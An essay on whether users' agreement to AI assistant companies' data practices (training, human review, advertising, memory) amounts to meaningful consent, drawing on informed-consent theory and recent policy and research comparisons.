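# Meaningful Consent to Data Disclosure When People Depend on AI Assistants

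## What makes consent meaningful, and what assistant users are asked to accept

People use general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to draft letters, plan budgets, check symptoms and talk through quarrels, and in doing so they disclose a good deal about themselves. The companies that run the assistants can keep these conversations and use them for other purposes, and they often cite the user's agreement as permission. Whether such agreement is meaningful is an old question in privacy law. Assistants complicate it because some people come to rely on them for work or company, and people who rely on a service find it harder to refuse its terms.

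### One question, several permissions

A woman who notices one evening that two of her fingers have gone numb, after her doctor's office has closed, might tell an AI assistant about the numbness, her age, the medicine she takes and her fear of losing her job if she cannot type. Asking an assistant about health is common. Healthcare Dive reported an OpenAI survey in which three in five US adults said they had used AI tools for health questions in the previous three months; 55% said they had checked or explored symptoms. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health care, and that seven in ten of those conversations take place outside normal clinic hours.

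She wants an answer, and the company's computers must process her words to produce one. The company may also use her message for other purposes. With memory switched on, the assistant stores the numbness or the medicine as a fact about her and uses it later, perhaps when she asks for an exercise plan. With personalization, the company adapts its answers, or the advertising beside them, to what it knows about her. In training, the company uses her words to change or improve a model that serves other people too. In human review, an employee or contractor reads what she wrote.

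These uses differ in who benefits and who can see the message. The answer benefits the woman, and the memory mostly does too, while training mainly helps the company and its other customers. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five services, treating training, human review and advertising separately. It found that all five companies train on consumer chats by default and reserve the right to have people read them. Yet the woman has only clicked one button at sign-up and typed one message.

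### What consent does

Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. Reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend unless they gave permission. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". If the consent was not real, there was no permission, and the act is still wrong even if there is paperwork recording consent.

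According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else's action under a particular description of that action. The woman who agreed to have her question answered has not thereby agreed to its use in training, even though both uses involve the same words. A company may ask for permission to train on her question too, but it then has to describe that use.

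According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for requiring consent procedures is stronger when the risk is greater, the matter is more private, or whoever is asking has greater conflicts of interest. A patient who silently holds out an arm has done enough to consent to a routine blood draw, and the woman who types her question has likewise done enough to consent to its use in answering her. The company needs more than this for further uses of a health message, because the message is private and the company has its own interest in her agreeing.

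### The account of informed consent in medicine

Medical ethics has the most developed theory of what a real yes consists of. Writers in that field usually list five elements, which Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, give as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. The professional tells the patient the relevant facts, the patient takes them in, nobody controls her decision, she is capable of making it, and she agrees. ("Disclosure" here means what the doctor tells the patient. Its counterpart online is a notice, a company's statement of its practices.)

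Faden and Beauchamp accept the list as a summary of practice but reject it as a definition. A physician about to undergo a familiar procedure can give well-informed consent even if nobody has explained anything to her. They also find "agreeing" too weak a word for the last element. On their definition, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally *authorizes* a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and in the substantial absence of control by others. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal assents to it in a sense but does not authorize it. Authorizing means using whatever right or power one has in the matter to give someone else the right to act, and taking on some responsibility for what follows. The person has to know that she is doing this, and many people who click "agree" to get past a screen probably do not.

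Faden and Beauchamp also describe a second, institutional sense of the term, "effective consent", which is consent that satisfies whatever rules apply. Consent can meet either sense without meeting the other. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought, gives a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorized the operation, but her consent is not effective. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form could count as valid consent even if the patient had not understood it, provided a reasonable person would have. Similarly, a user's clicks on an assistant's sign-up page can count as effective consent while authorizing very little.

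Faden and Beauchamp consider one set of consent rules better than another, other things being equal, if it produces more genuine authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer consents that are not genuine. A rule that treats silence as consent is likely to accept many that are not genuine.

They meant all this only for medicine and research, so applying it to chat data is an imperfect analogy. A doctor can watch a patient's face and explain again, while a company shows the same screen to millions of people. The company is also usually asking for something less serious than surgery.

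### Five tests

From this account one can draw five tests for an assistant user's agreement. The table applies them to training use of the woman's message.

| Test | Root in medical and research ethics | What it would take in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Disclosure of the facts | The company has told her, in a place she could be expected to look, that it may train on her messages |
| Understood | Comprehension | She grasps that her words may help to change a model other people use |
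| Voluntary | Absence of control by others | She could have refused without heavy loss |
| Specific | Authorization of a described act | She said yes to training use itself, and not only to a bundle that contained it |
| Revocable | The right to withdraw from research | She can change her mind, and the company then stops |

The table omits competence because competence determines whom to ask for consent, a role Faden and Beauchamp call gatekeeping. Competence also depends on the task and the moment. A frightened adult at midnight may be able to describe her symptoms but poorly placed to weigh data terms, which is a reason not to present them to her then. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) includes a similar condition in its definition of meaningful consent, which requires that people be able to assess the drawbacks and benefits of agreeing.

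The requirement that consent be revocable comes from research ethics, where a participant may leave a study at any point. It is also absent from Faden and Beauchamp's definition. One argument for the right to leave is that participants who could not end the agreement would be under another's arbitrary control. This argument applies to assistant users too, because chat data can outlast the conversation by years, though a company can more easily stop using a user's messages in future training than remove their influence from a finished model.

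Consent can be broad and still be meaningful. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a person can give broad authorization, and since 2018 US federal rules have let people who give blood in a medical trial approve its use in future trials without being asked each time. But the description a user agrees to has to be close enough to what the company later does for the user to recognize it.

The main dispute is whether people must understand what they consent to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a patient who does not bother to listen to her doctor's plain explanation still gives valid consent. Faden and Beauchamp require actual understanding, as do Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, who would make companies produce reliable evidence that each person understands the terms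 that matter. A user who skips a short, clear screen has consented to its terms on the lenient view but not on the strict one. Even the lenient view, however, requires a real opportunity to understand.

### How notice and consent came to rest on privacy policies

Online, that opportunity mostly takes the form of a privacy policy, a company's written notice of what data it collects and what it does with them. The practice dates from the late 1990s. Solove recounts that websites began posting these notices voluntarily, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took up the practice. In a 1998 report to Congress, the FTC wrote that a site could easily give notice by posting its practices, and that a visitor could choose by "simply clicking a box". The agency gave the notices some force by treating broken promises in them as a deceptive trade practice, but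 it let companies decide what to promise.

Under this approach, known as notice and consent or notice and choice, a visitor who dislikes the policy can leave, or opt out where the company allows it. A visitor who does nothing counts as having agreed, except under European law, which requires an affirmative act. The approach had a reasonable economic rationale. Companies know more than their customers about how they handle data, much as the seller of a used car knows more than the buyer about its faults. Publishing policies was supposed to close that gap, so that customers would compare them and competition would improve the terms.

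All of this depends on people reading the policies. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long that would take. They counted the words in the policies of 75 of the most popular websites, which ran from 144 words to 7,669, with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a typical rate for someone with a high school education, the median policy takes about ten minutes. From audience figures for March 2008, adjusted for repeat visits, they estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would then take

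1,462 policies × 10 minutes ≈ 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year,

or 40 minutes a day, with a range from 181 to 304 hours. (Their conclusion puts the figure at 201 hours, but 244 is what their inputs yield.) They also ran an online study with 212 participants, whom they timed as they looked for answers in one of six policies. Going by the time people took over one basic question, skimming would still cost 154 hours a year. They priced full reading by every American online at about $781 billion annually, against online advertising revenue of about $21 billion in 2007.

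The yearly number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate, because McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate it from monthly and weekly data. But even if the total were half as large, nobody would spend that much time reading privacy policies. The result is strong evidence against notice and consent as a system for the whole web.

Reading time is a weaker objection when someone is deciding about a single assistant. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that privacy policies remain the main source for chatbot users who want to know what happens to their conversations, and that OpenAI relied on at least six separate documents. Six documents of the 2008 median length would take about an hour to read, which someone who talks to an assistant every day could spare. She might still not understand the terms. Solove argues that short notices leave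 out important information, that people do not read long ones, and that even experts cannot fully foresee what algorithms will do with personal data.

### Two kinds of dependence

A person depends on an assistant when giving it up would leave her worse off. The dependence is functional when she would find tasks harder without it. For example, she might write reports more slowly or no longer trust her own decisions. The dependence is emotional when she would lose support or attachment.

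Psychologists have begun to measure something close to this distinction. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) asked 386 people in Spain to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 6. Nearly all of them used these models almost daily or felt significantly dependent on them. Six statements concern instrumental dependency ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions") and six concern relationship dependency ("It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone"). The two sets of answers shared about a third of their variance, so the two kinds of dependency overlap but are distinct. The average rating for every statement was on the disagreement side of the scale, even though the sample was chosen for heavy use. Strong dependence is evidently not typical of frequent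 users, and Tran and colleagues add that dependency need not imply dysfunction.

The relationship item "I share details about my private life with it" had the highest average of the six. Disclosure is therefore part of how the scale defines emotional dependence, so using the scale to show that emotionally dependent people disclose more would be partly circular.

Functional dependence can make it harder for consent to meet the voluntary and revocable tests. If refusing a data use means losing the assistant, a user whose job now depends on it loses far more by refusing than a newcomer would, and she faces that loss again if she wants to withdraw consent later. Dependence doesn't necessarily weaken her understanding, since a heavy user may know the product better than most. If the company lets her keep the service while refusing to let her data be used for training, functional dependence does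 little to undermine that choice.

Emotional dependence also threatens those two tests, along with understanding and specificity. A user who treats the assistant as a confidant may forget that there is a company behind it. In the Spanish sample, both kinds of dependency correlated with higher trust in the assistant, on a measure that included trust in its handling of personal data, though the correlation doesn't show which came first. A lonely person who confides in the assistant sees herself as agreeing to be listened to, and may never have considered training or human review.

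Neither kind of dependence has much effect on whether consent is informed, because that test concerns what the company has told its users. Most people click "agree" before they rely on the assistant, so dependence affects their first agreement less than it affects their acceptance of later changes to the terms and their attempts to withdraw.

### Two views of the same click

Those who take the woman's agreement at face value can say that she is an adult who knows, at least roughly, that a company runs the assistant. At eleven at night she got an answer that no clinic would have given her before morning. Needing something does not by itself make accepting it involuntary; otherwise no sick person could consent to treatment. Solove, a severe critic of privacy consent, grants that some people gladly trade data for free services and that autonomy requires some freedom to choose even in imperfect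 circumstances. Consent is also not always the best protection. In studies of anonymized health records, where the main danger is a security breach that few patients could assess, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that legal and technical safeguards may do more good than asking each patient. One could argue the same about training on chats from which a company has removed the names.

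Critics reply that the click shows only that she wanted to get on with her question. She had not read the policy, and if she already depended on the assistant for her work, she could not bargain over it. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, she assented but authorized almost nothing. Many legal scholars now have similar doubts. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, says that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves", and Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, trace a similar loss of confidence across US law, amid imbalances of power and information. Their criticism is strong against unread policies but applies less directly to dependence, which varies a great deal among users.

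The two sides come closest to agreeing about the answer itself, which she plainly asked for. They disagree most when a company requires her to accept every other use of her data to get that answer. If she can refuse training use and still ask about her hand, her choice is some evidence of what she wants, even if she uses the assistant every day. If she has to accept training use to keep asking, then the longer she has relied on the assistant, the less her click shows beyond how hard it would be for her to leave.

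## Training, human review and advertising: what companies do with conversations

How much the woman with the numb fingers can refuse depends on what the company does with her message. The company has separate rules for storage, safety checks, human review, training and advertising, and refusing one of these uses often leaves the others in place.

The fullest comparisons of these practices rely on what companies tell their users. King and colleagues examined six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) that by one estimate held nearly 90% of the US market for AI assistants. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening new accounts to see the notices shown to users. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, and a second member of the team checked each person's labels. Most of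 their categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they added others for practices not named in data privacy laws, such as the collection of training data.

Christakis compared OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, capturing help pages and settings screens as well as policies between 1 and 23 February 2026. Neither study had access to the companies' internal operations, so both are good evidence of what companies reserve the right to do but much weaker evidence of how often they do it.

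### Storage and safety checks

Companies must process a message to answer it, whatever the user's settings, but they differ considerably in how long they store it afterward. As of June 2026, an ordinary ChatGPT chat stayed in the account until the user deleted it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. In May 2025, Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could change that period to three or 36 months.

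At Anthropic, how long conversations are stored depends on whether the user allows training. When Anthropic (2025) asked users to decide, it extended storage to five years for those who allowed training and kept the earlier limit of 30 days on its back-end systems for those who refused. Christakis argues that tying storage to training may make the consent less specific, although users can end the five-year period for a conversation by deleting it.

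King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and concluded that all six developers appeared to keep at least some chat data with no time limit, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. Indefinite retention differs considerably between companies. At OpenAI, it mostly means a saved history that many users want and can delete themselves. Meta reserves more discretion, keeping information for "as long as we need it" to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own interests and those of others.

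Users who want less of their data stored can open a temporary chat, which some services call incognito or private. These chats do not appear in the user's history and are not used for training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and if the user saves the chat, their ordinary settings apply to it. The mode also protects only users who remember to turn it on before they start typing.

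Companies run automated checks on messages to catch misuse. Anthropic, for example, uses versions of its own model to classify conversations as they happen. Under terms in force in July 2026, if its systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the safety score for up to seven. It may still use a flagged chat to improve its safety models even if the user has turned off training. Users cannot turn off the checks themselves, with good reason, since the people the checks are meant to catch would be the first to do so. Because the company is not really asking for consent to these checks, it has to justify them by the harm they prevent.

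### Who may read a conversation

As of December 2026, OpenAI says authorized staff or contractors may read chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. Google's approach is similar for Keep Activity, the setting that saves a user's Gemini chats. Google (2026) told users in May that with the setting off it would still use their chats to reply and to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

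Google also warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Christakis treats this warning as a benchmark for candour, and OpenAI's help page now includes a similar one. The advice is clear, but the woman could hardly follow it, because she cannot ask about numb fingers, her medicine and her job without entering sensitive information. The product also invites such questions.

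The companies describe human review as limited, but Christakis found that they rarely specify when a person's chat becomes eligible for it. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the user's account before a reviewer sees it. This helps, though people often identify themselves in what they write. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters also identified at least one person from the material.

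Separating a chat from a user's account makes it harder for reviewers to identify the user, but it also prevents the user from finding and deleting the copy. Google (2025) told users that it kept reviewed conversations separately from their accounts for up to three years, even if they deleted their activity. Christakis found the same retention period in February 2026.

### Training and the limits of opting out

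Training adjusts the many numbers that make up a language model so that its answers come closer to chosen examples or to what people prefer. A company can use chats as examples, as evidence of which answers satisfied people, or as material for its safety classifiers. Christakis points out that companies tend to cover all these uses with one phrase, such as "help improve". Google (2026) stated in August that its purposes for using Gemini data, including developing new services and measuring performance, extend to its generative AI models.

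King and colleagues' main finding is that all six developers train on chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Their table marks Amazon "Not Specified" because its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chat window. Anthropic still required an opt-in when they collected its policies, and they updated the finding after the company announced in August 2025 that it would change this. Google and Meta wrote only that they *could* use chats this way. The finding reliably describes what the defaults permit. Christakis reached the same conclusion about the default in February 2026, though DeepSeek's settings were unclear. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, updated in November 2026, training remains on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

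King and colleagues also report, on thinner evidence, that four of the six appear to include children's chats in training. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. The researchers inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because those companies admitted teenagers and described no separate treatment for them. Their account of Amazon is also inconsistent, because their table lists it as refusing accounts to this age group. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept them as users, though it did not verify age at sign-up. By August 2026, parents with a linked teen account could control the training setting on OpenAI's service, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

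Adults can usually opt out of training, but what they give up by doing so differs by company. A ChatGPT user who turns training off keeps her whole chat history. In Gemini, one setting controls both, so a user who refuses training also stops new chats from appearing in her saved activity. Someone who returns every week to the same conversation about her health or her work has a practical reason to leave the setting on, whatever she thinks about training. Christakis criticized this arrangement in February 2026, and it was still in Google's terms in July, as quoted by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. In 2025, King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta.

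Rating an answer can also undo an opt-out. Suppose the woman has turned training off in ChatGPT, gets a poor answer about her hand and clicks the thumbs-down button. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including what she wrote about her medicine and her fear of losing her job. She clicked to say that the answer was bad. Unless she knew the rule, she did not authorize the training in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. OpenAI explains the rule on its help pages. xAI has the same rule for Grok, and Christakis found it on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out.

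| Service | What opting out of training costs | What the company may still do | What happens if the user rates an answer | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No loss of chat history | Have staff read chats for security, support or legal reasons | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | OpenAI, November 2026; OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Gemini | New chats do not appear in saved activity | Have reviewers read chats for protection; make anonymized data from chats to improve services | Google may use the feedback in training | Google, May 2026; ConductAtlas, July 2026 |
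| Claude | No stated loss; back-end storage stays at 30 days | Use flagged chats to improve safety models | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and keeps feedback for five years | Christakis, February 2026; Anthropic, November 2025; Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Grok | No loss of access | Have staff review chats for security or legal reasons | xAI may train on the whole conversation | Christakis, February 2026 |

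Turning off ChatGPT's main training switch stops training only for certain products and purposes. OpenAI has separate training controls for voice and for some data from its coding tool, Codex. Even with the main switch off, it may train on what people do in sessions of Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, though few people who use ChatGPT for everyday questions will run into that exception.

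### Advertising

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in May 2024. On 9 February 2026, the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its Free and low-cost Go plans. By October it was gradually extending them to other regions, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The advertisements are labeled and appear below answers. OpenAI's system chooses them based on what the user is discussing, her general location, her language and advertisers' bids, among other factors. If personalization is on, it can also use her past chats, the assistant's memories about her and her responses to earlier advertisements.

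Christakis found that ad personalization was on by default in the US test. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a prompt that let users decline personalization, so OpenAI now seems to ask at least some people. Users who decline still see ads based on the topic of the current chat. To avoid ads entirely, a user on the Free plan has to either pay for a higher plan or accept fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. These conditions matter much more to someone who relies on the assistant all day than to someone who asks two questions a week.

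OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about personal health, so the woman should not see one under the answer about her fingers. This rule covers where advertisements appear, but does not settle whether OpenAI could use a past health conversation to help select an advertisement beside a later chat about keyboards if the user has personalization and memory switched on.

OpenAI also promises that it never sells user data to advertisers or shows them conversations. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. There is no reason to doubt this, and Christakis regards the "no sale" commitments of all five companies as genuine. But OpenAI still earns money from conversations by selling advertising space beside them.

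Meta has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize advertising since December 2025. The assistant is built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, so a conversation in one app could affect what a person sees in another, where she has less reason to connect the two. Other companies had kept advertising out of their assistants when Christakis compared them. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, but said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January 2026 that there were no plans for advertisements in Gemini, though the trade magazine *Adweek* had reported the opposite a month earlier. Altman changed his mind about advertising in less than two years, and a person may well keep using the same assistant for longer than that.

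### What deletion cannot undo

If the woman deletes her chat, OpenAI removes it from her account at once. It deletes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from her identity or must keep it for security or legal reasons. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve data in its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI told users that legal duties could delay deletion but that the order did not change their choices about training.

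Anthropic says that turning training off keeps both a user's earlier and new chats out of future training, but does not remove her data from training runs already under way or from finished models. OpenAI promises users who opt out that it will not train on their new conversations.

Training a model on her message slightly changes numbers that millions of other examples also change. Nobody can easily tell afterwards how much any one person's message contributed, and the finished model doesn't hold her message as a file that somebody could find and erase. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive.

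Computer scientists have looked for ways to remove a person's data from a model with less computation than full retraining, an approach called "machine unlearning". *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses one method, SISA, short for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data in slices and saving a copy of the model at every stage. The finished system combines the answers of all the models. When someone withdraws, the developer returns to the copy saved before that person's data was added and retrains only that model from there. With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal would mean retraining on at most a twentieth of the data.

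This works only for developers who built their system that way from the start, but a large language model normally learns from all its data together. Pistilli and Trevelin add that such methods become computationally difficult at scale and cannot retract text that a model has already produced and people have shared. France's data protection authority has recommended that developers periodically retrain their models to honour deletion requests, where that is proportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is practical, given the money and energy retraining takes. King and colleagues note that the FTC has made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data used to build them, though as of 2025 it had taken no privacy action against a large developer of language models.

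The leftover influence matters more if a model could repeat what she wrote. Models memorize some of their training text. Christakis describes a 2026 experiment in which Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 to reproduce 70.3%. Evidently, the safeguards in commercial products do not always stop models from reproducing memorized text.

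But a private chat is much harder to extract than a novel. The researchers could prompt the models with the book's known words, while a stranger would not know how the woman's message begins. Text that occurs many times in the training data is also easier to extract, and her message probably occurs once. Christakis found few public cases of a mainstream assistant revealing identifiable private chats, and Google DeepMind reported no personal information in the memorized output it checked from its Gemini 2 models. The risk is probably small for one ordinary message. It is larger for distinctive text that someone pastes into many conversations, such as a researcher's unpublished theory.

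### Is consent to training possible at all?

Pistilli and Trevelin conclude from problems like these that there is a "consent gap". They argue that people can agree to the initial use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model may later produce using that data. Their three arguments concern scope, time and future autonomy. They discuss all kinds of personal data, including photographs and recordings that companies collect from the web without telling anyone. Consent is more feasible for chat data, because the company has a relationship with the user and can ask her.

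The argument about scope is that nobody can foresee how a model will use what it has learned. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who agrees to record audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could then be used to deliver hate speech or endorse a politician. That is a serious worry about voices and faces, because the output still represents a particular person. It is less convincing for a chat about numb fingers, which contributes very little to a model's general ability. A patient who lets medical students watch her operation cannot foresee every patient they will later treat, but her consent is still real. She needs to know the kind of use and its main risks. A notice could explain both to a chat user, though the phrase "help improve our services" does not.

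Their argument about time is stronger. They point out that people can normally withdraw consent, while a model keeps what it has learned and may pass some of it on to later models. Consent to training therefore only partly meets the revocable test, because a user can stop future use of her conversations but cannot undo past use. Consent to something irreversible can still be valid. Faden and Beauchamp's kidney donor cannot ask for the kidney back, but a surgeon has to tell the donor so before the operation. Anthropic states the limit on withdrawal plainly, but on a help page about how long it stores data. A user deciding whether to allow training would need to see it next to the switch.

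Pistilli and Trevelin describe an "autonomy trap", in which people, by freely consenting, help build systems that later narrow their choices. One of their examples is Target, the US retailer, which inferred from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products that a teenage girl was pregnant, and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew. The example fits personalized advertising in an assistant fairly well, since a company with months of a user's chats can infer things she never stated. It fits training less well, because if she refuses, the company will train much the same model on other people's chats, and a bank or an employer could still use that model to judge her. Her consent makes almost no difference to that danger, so protection has to come from rules about how others may use models.

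### The companies' case

Companies have a respectable case for using conversations. OpenAI argues that training on people's content exposes its models to real-world problems and makes them more accurate, capable and safe. Microsoft has argued that varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. One could add that the woman's answer was probably better because earlier users' chats had gone into training, and that someone who benefits from those chats but withholds her own leaves others to contribute. Reviewers and safety checks can catch people who use an assistant to harm someone. Users can opt out of training, and ChatGPT users can do so without losing their history. Advertising helps pay for free access, and OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025, when only about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users had a subscription.

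Most of this supports asking people to share their chats, but it gives less support for treating silence as consent, particularly for health information. Christakis cites a *Consumer Reports* survey of more than 2,000 US adults, published in January 2024, in which 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information and fewer than 29% accepted its use in training. People do not always act in line with their survey answers, but these answers give little reason to assume that users who leave the setting unchanged approve of what it does.

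The companies also treat their business customers differently. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not train on content from business workspaces unless the organization chooses to share it. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which businesses get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for. A company can build a leading assistant while asking consumers first. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users submitted feedback or opted in, and it was already one of the leading developers. A company could still argue that it needs consumers' chats all the more because it leaves business data alone, and Anthropic presumably changed its policy because it expected a benefit.

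## How an assistant's memory turns conversations into a profile

An assistant's memory keeps what the woman said about her numb fingers linked to her, whereas training blends her message into a model that millions of people share. The record about her can grow with every later conversation.

### From a remark to a stored fact

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides the process into three stages. The system extracts statements about the user from her conversations, selects those relevant to a new request, and uses them in its answer. Suppose the woman writes that two of her fingers are numb and that she types for a living. A model condenses this into a short note, which the company stores with her account. Weeks later, she asks which laptop to buy. The system finds the note and adds it to the model's input along with her question, and the model recommends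 a laptop with a light keyboard. Adding the note changes the model's input but not the model itself.

Systems retrieve notes in different ways. *PersistBench* (2026) tests models that receive them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in its experiment, retrieved nine notes for each question using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

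ChatGPT can remember things about a user in three ways. The user can ask it to remember something, such as that she is vegetarian. The system can also save a detail unasked because it seems useful. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories only as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also mentions details saved unasked. Finally, the system can draw on whole past conversations without keeping a fixed list of facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process reads many chats and keeps revising what it has gathered from them, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore" after the trip. Bonifacic (2026) reported the latest version of this process on 4 June in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

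On some plans, memory can also use the user's files and the contents of connected apps such as Gmail. The user has to connect Gmail first, and many people might not want to. Respondents to the survey in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were generally unwilling to give chatbots access to their email or search history in exchange for better service.

ChatGPT's memory feature has changed considerably while keeping the same name. When OpenAI launched it in April 2024, it kept a list of notes. In April 2025, the company extended it to all past conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, people who had already opted out of memory were exempt by default. People who had left memory on just for the notes apparently had to act to avoid the broader version.

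### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The participants used this right to request their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the researchers. The histories record each time ChatGPT used its internal memory tool, so the researchers could trace each memory entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 participants.

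To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, and the researchers attribute the other 96% of entries to the system. A keyword search misses requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I don't eat meat". The terms they list are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requests is probably higher than 4%, but users could have started most of the entries only if the search missed the great majority of their requests.

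The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the entries contained. It found personal data in 28% of them and, in 7%, what the GDPR calls special-category data, which covers sensitive information such as health and religion. Health information was the most common sensitive kind, and 35% of participants had some in memory. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. The 28% is also probably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That definition would cover almost any note about the account holder.

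OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked it to. Users seem to have asked for so few of the entries that the training evidently did not always work. The company now says, more accurately, on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the memory entries as containing psychological content. Nearly three quarters of those entries recorded a desire, a category that included everyday preferences and goals, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Some entries were more intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. Another described a user's dependence on the assistant, noting that they relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

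On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which Dash and colleagues also report as 84% of memories being grounded in what users had said. Common words would appear in the history anyway, and the researchers counted earlier memories as part of it. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. In a more informative test, they asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, though some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that it did not have. For one user who had asked for bands like Nirvana, the assistant stored the memory "User likes Nirvana".

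An entry can match the user's words and still be wrong about the user. Zhang and colleagues had people check statements that an open model had extracted from real conversations, and the checkers were unsure about many of them. In 54% of the uncertain cases, the model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. Commercial systems may make these mistakes less often, but Dash and colleagues' data contain similar ones.

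The 80 participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and the United States, and 58 were men. People willing to donate their chats may worry less about privacy than most users, and so may have told ChatGPT more. The entries also come from the list of saved memories, which OpenAI now calls a legacy system. The study is good evidence that an assistant can build up a personal record mostly without being asked, but it doesn't show how much the newer system, which has no such list to count, keeps about anyone.

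Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool meant to warn users what memory might infer from a message and to suggest a wording that reveals less. In one of their examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. They adapted open models using examples from five users, then tested the rewriting on about 36 messages that had each produced a memory. GPT-4o judged that the new wording revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for one version of the tool and in every case for another. Two of the researchers reached similar results, and found that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases for the first version and 91% for the second.

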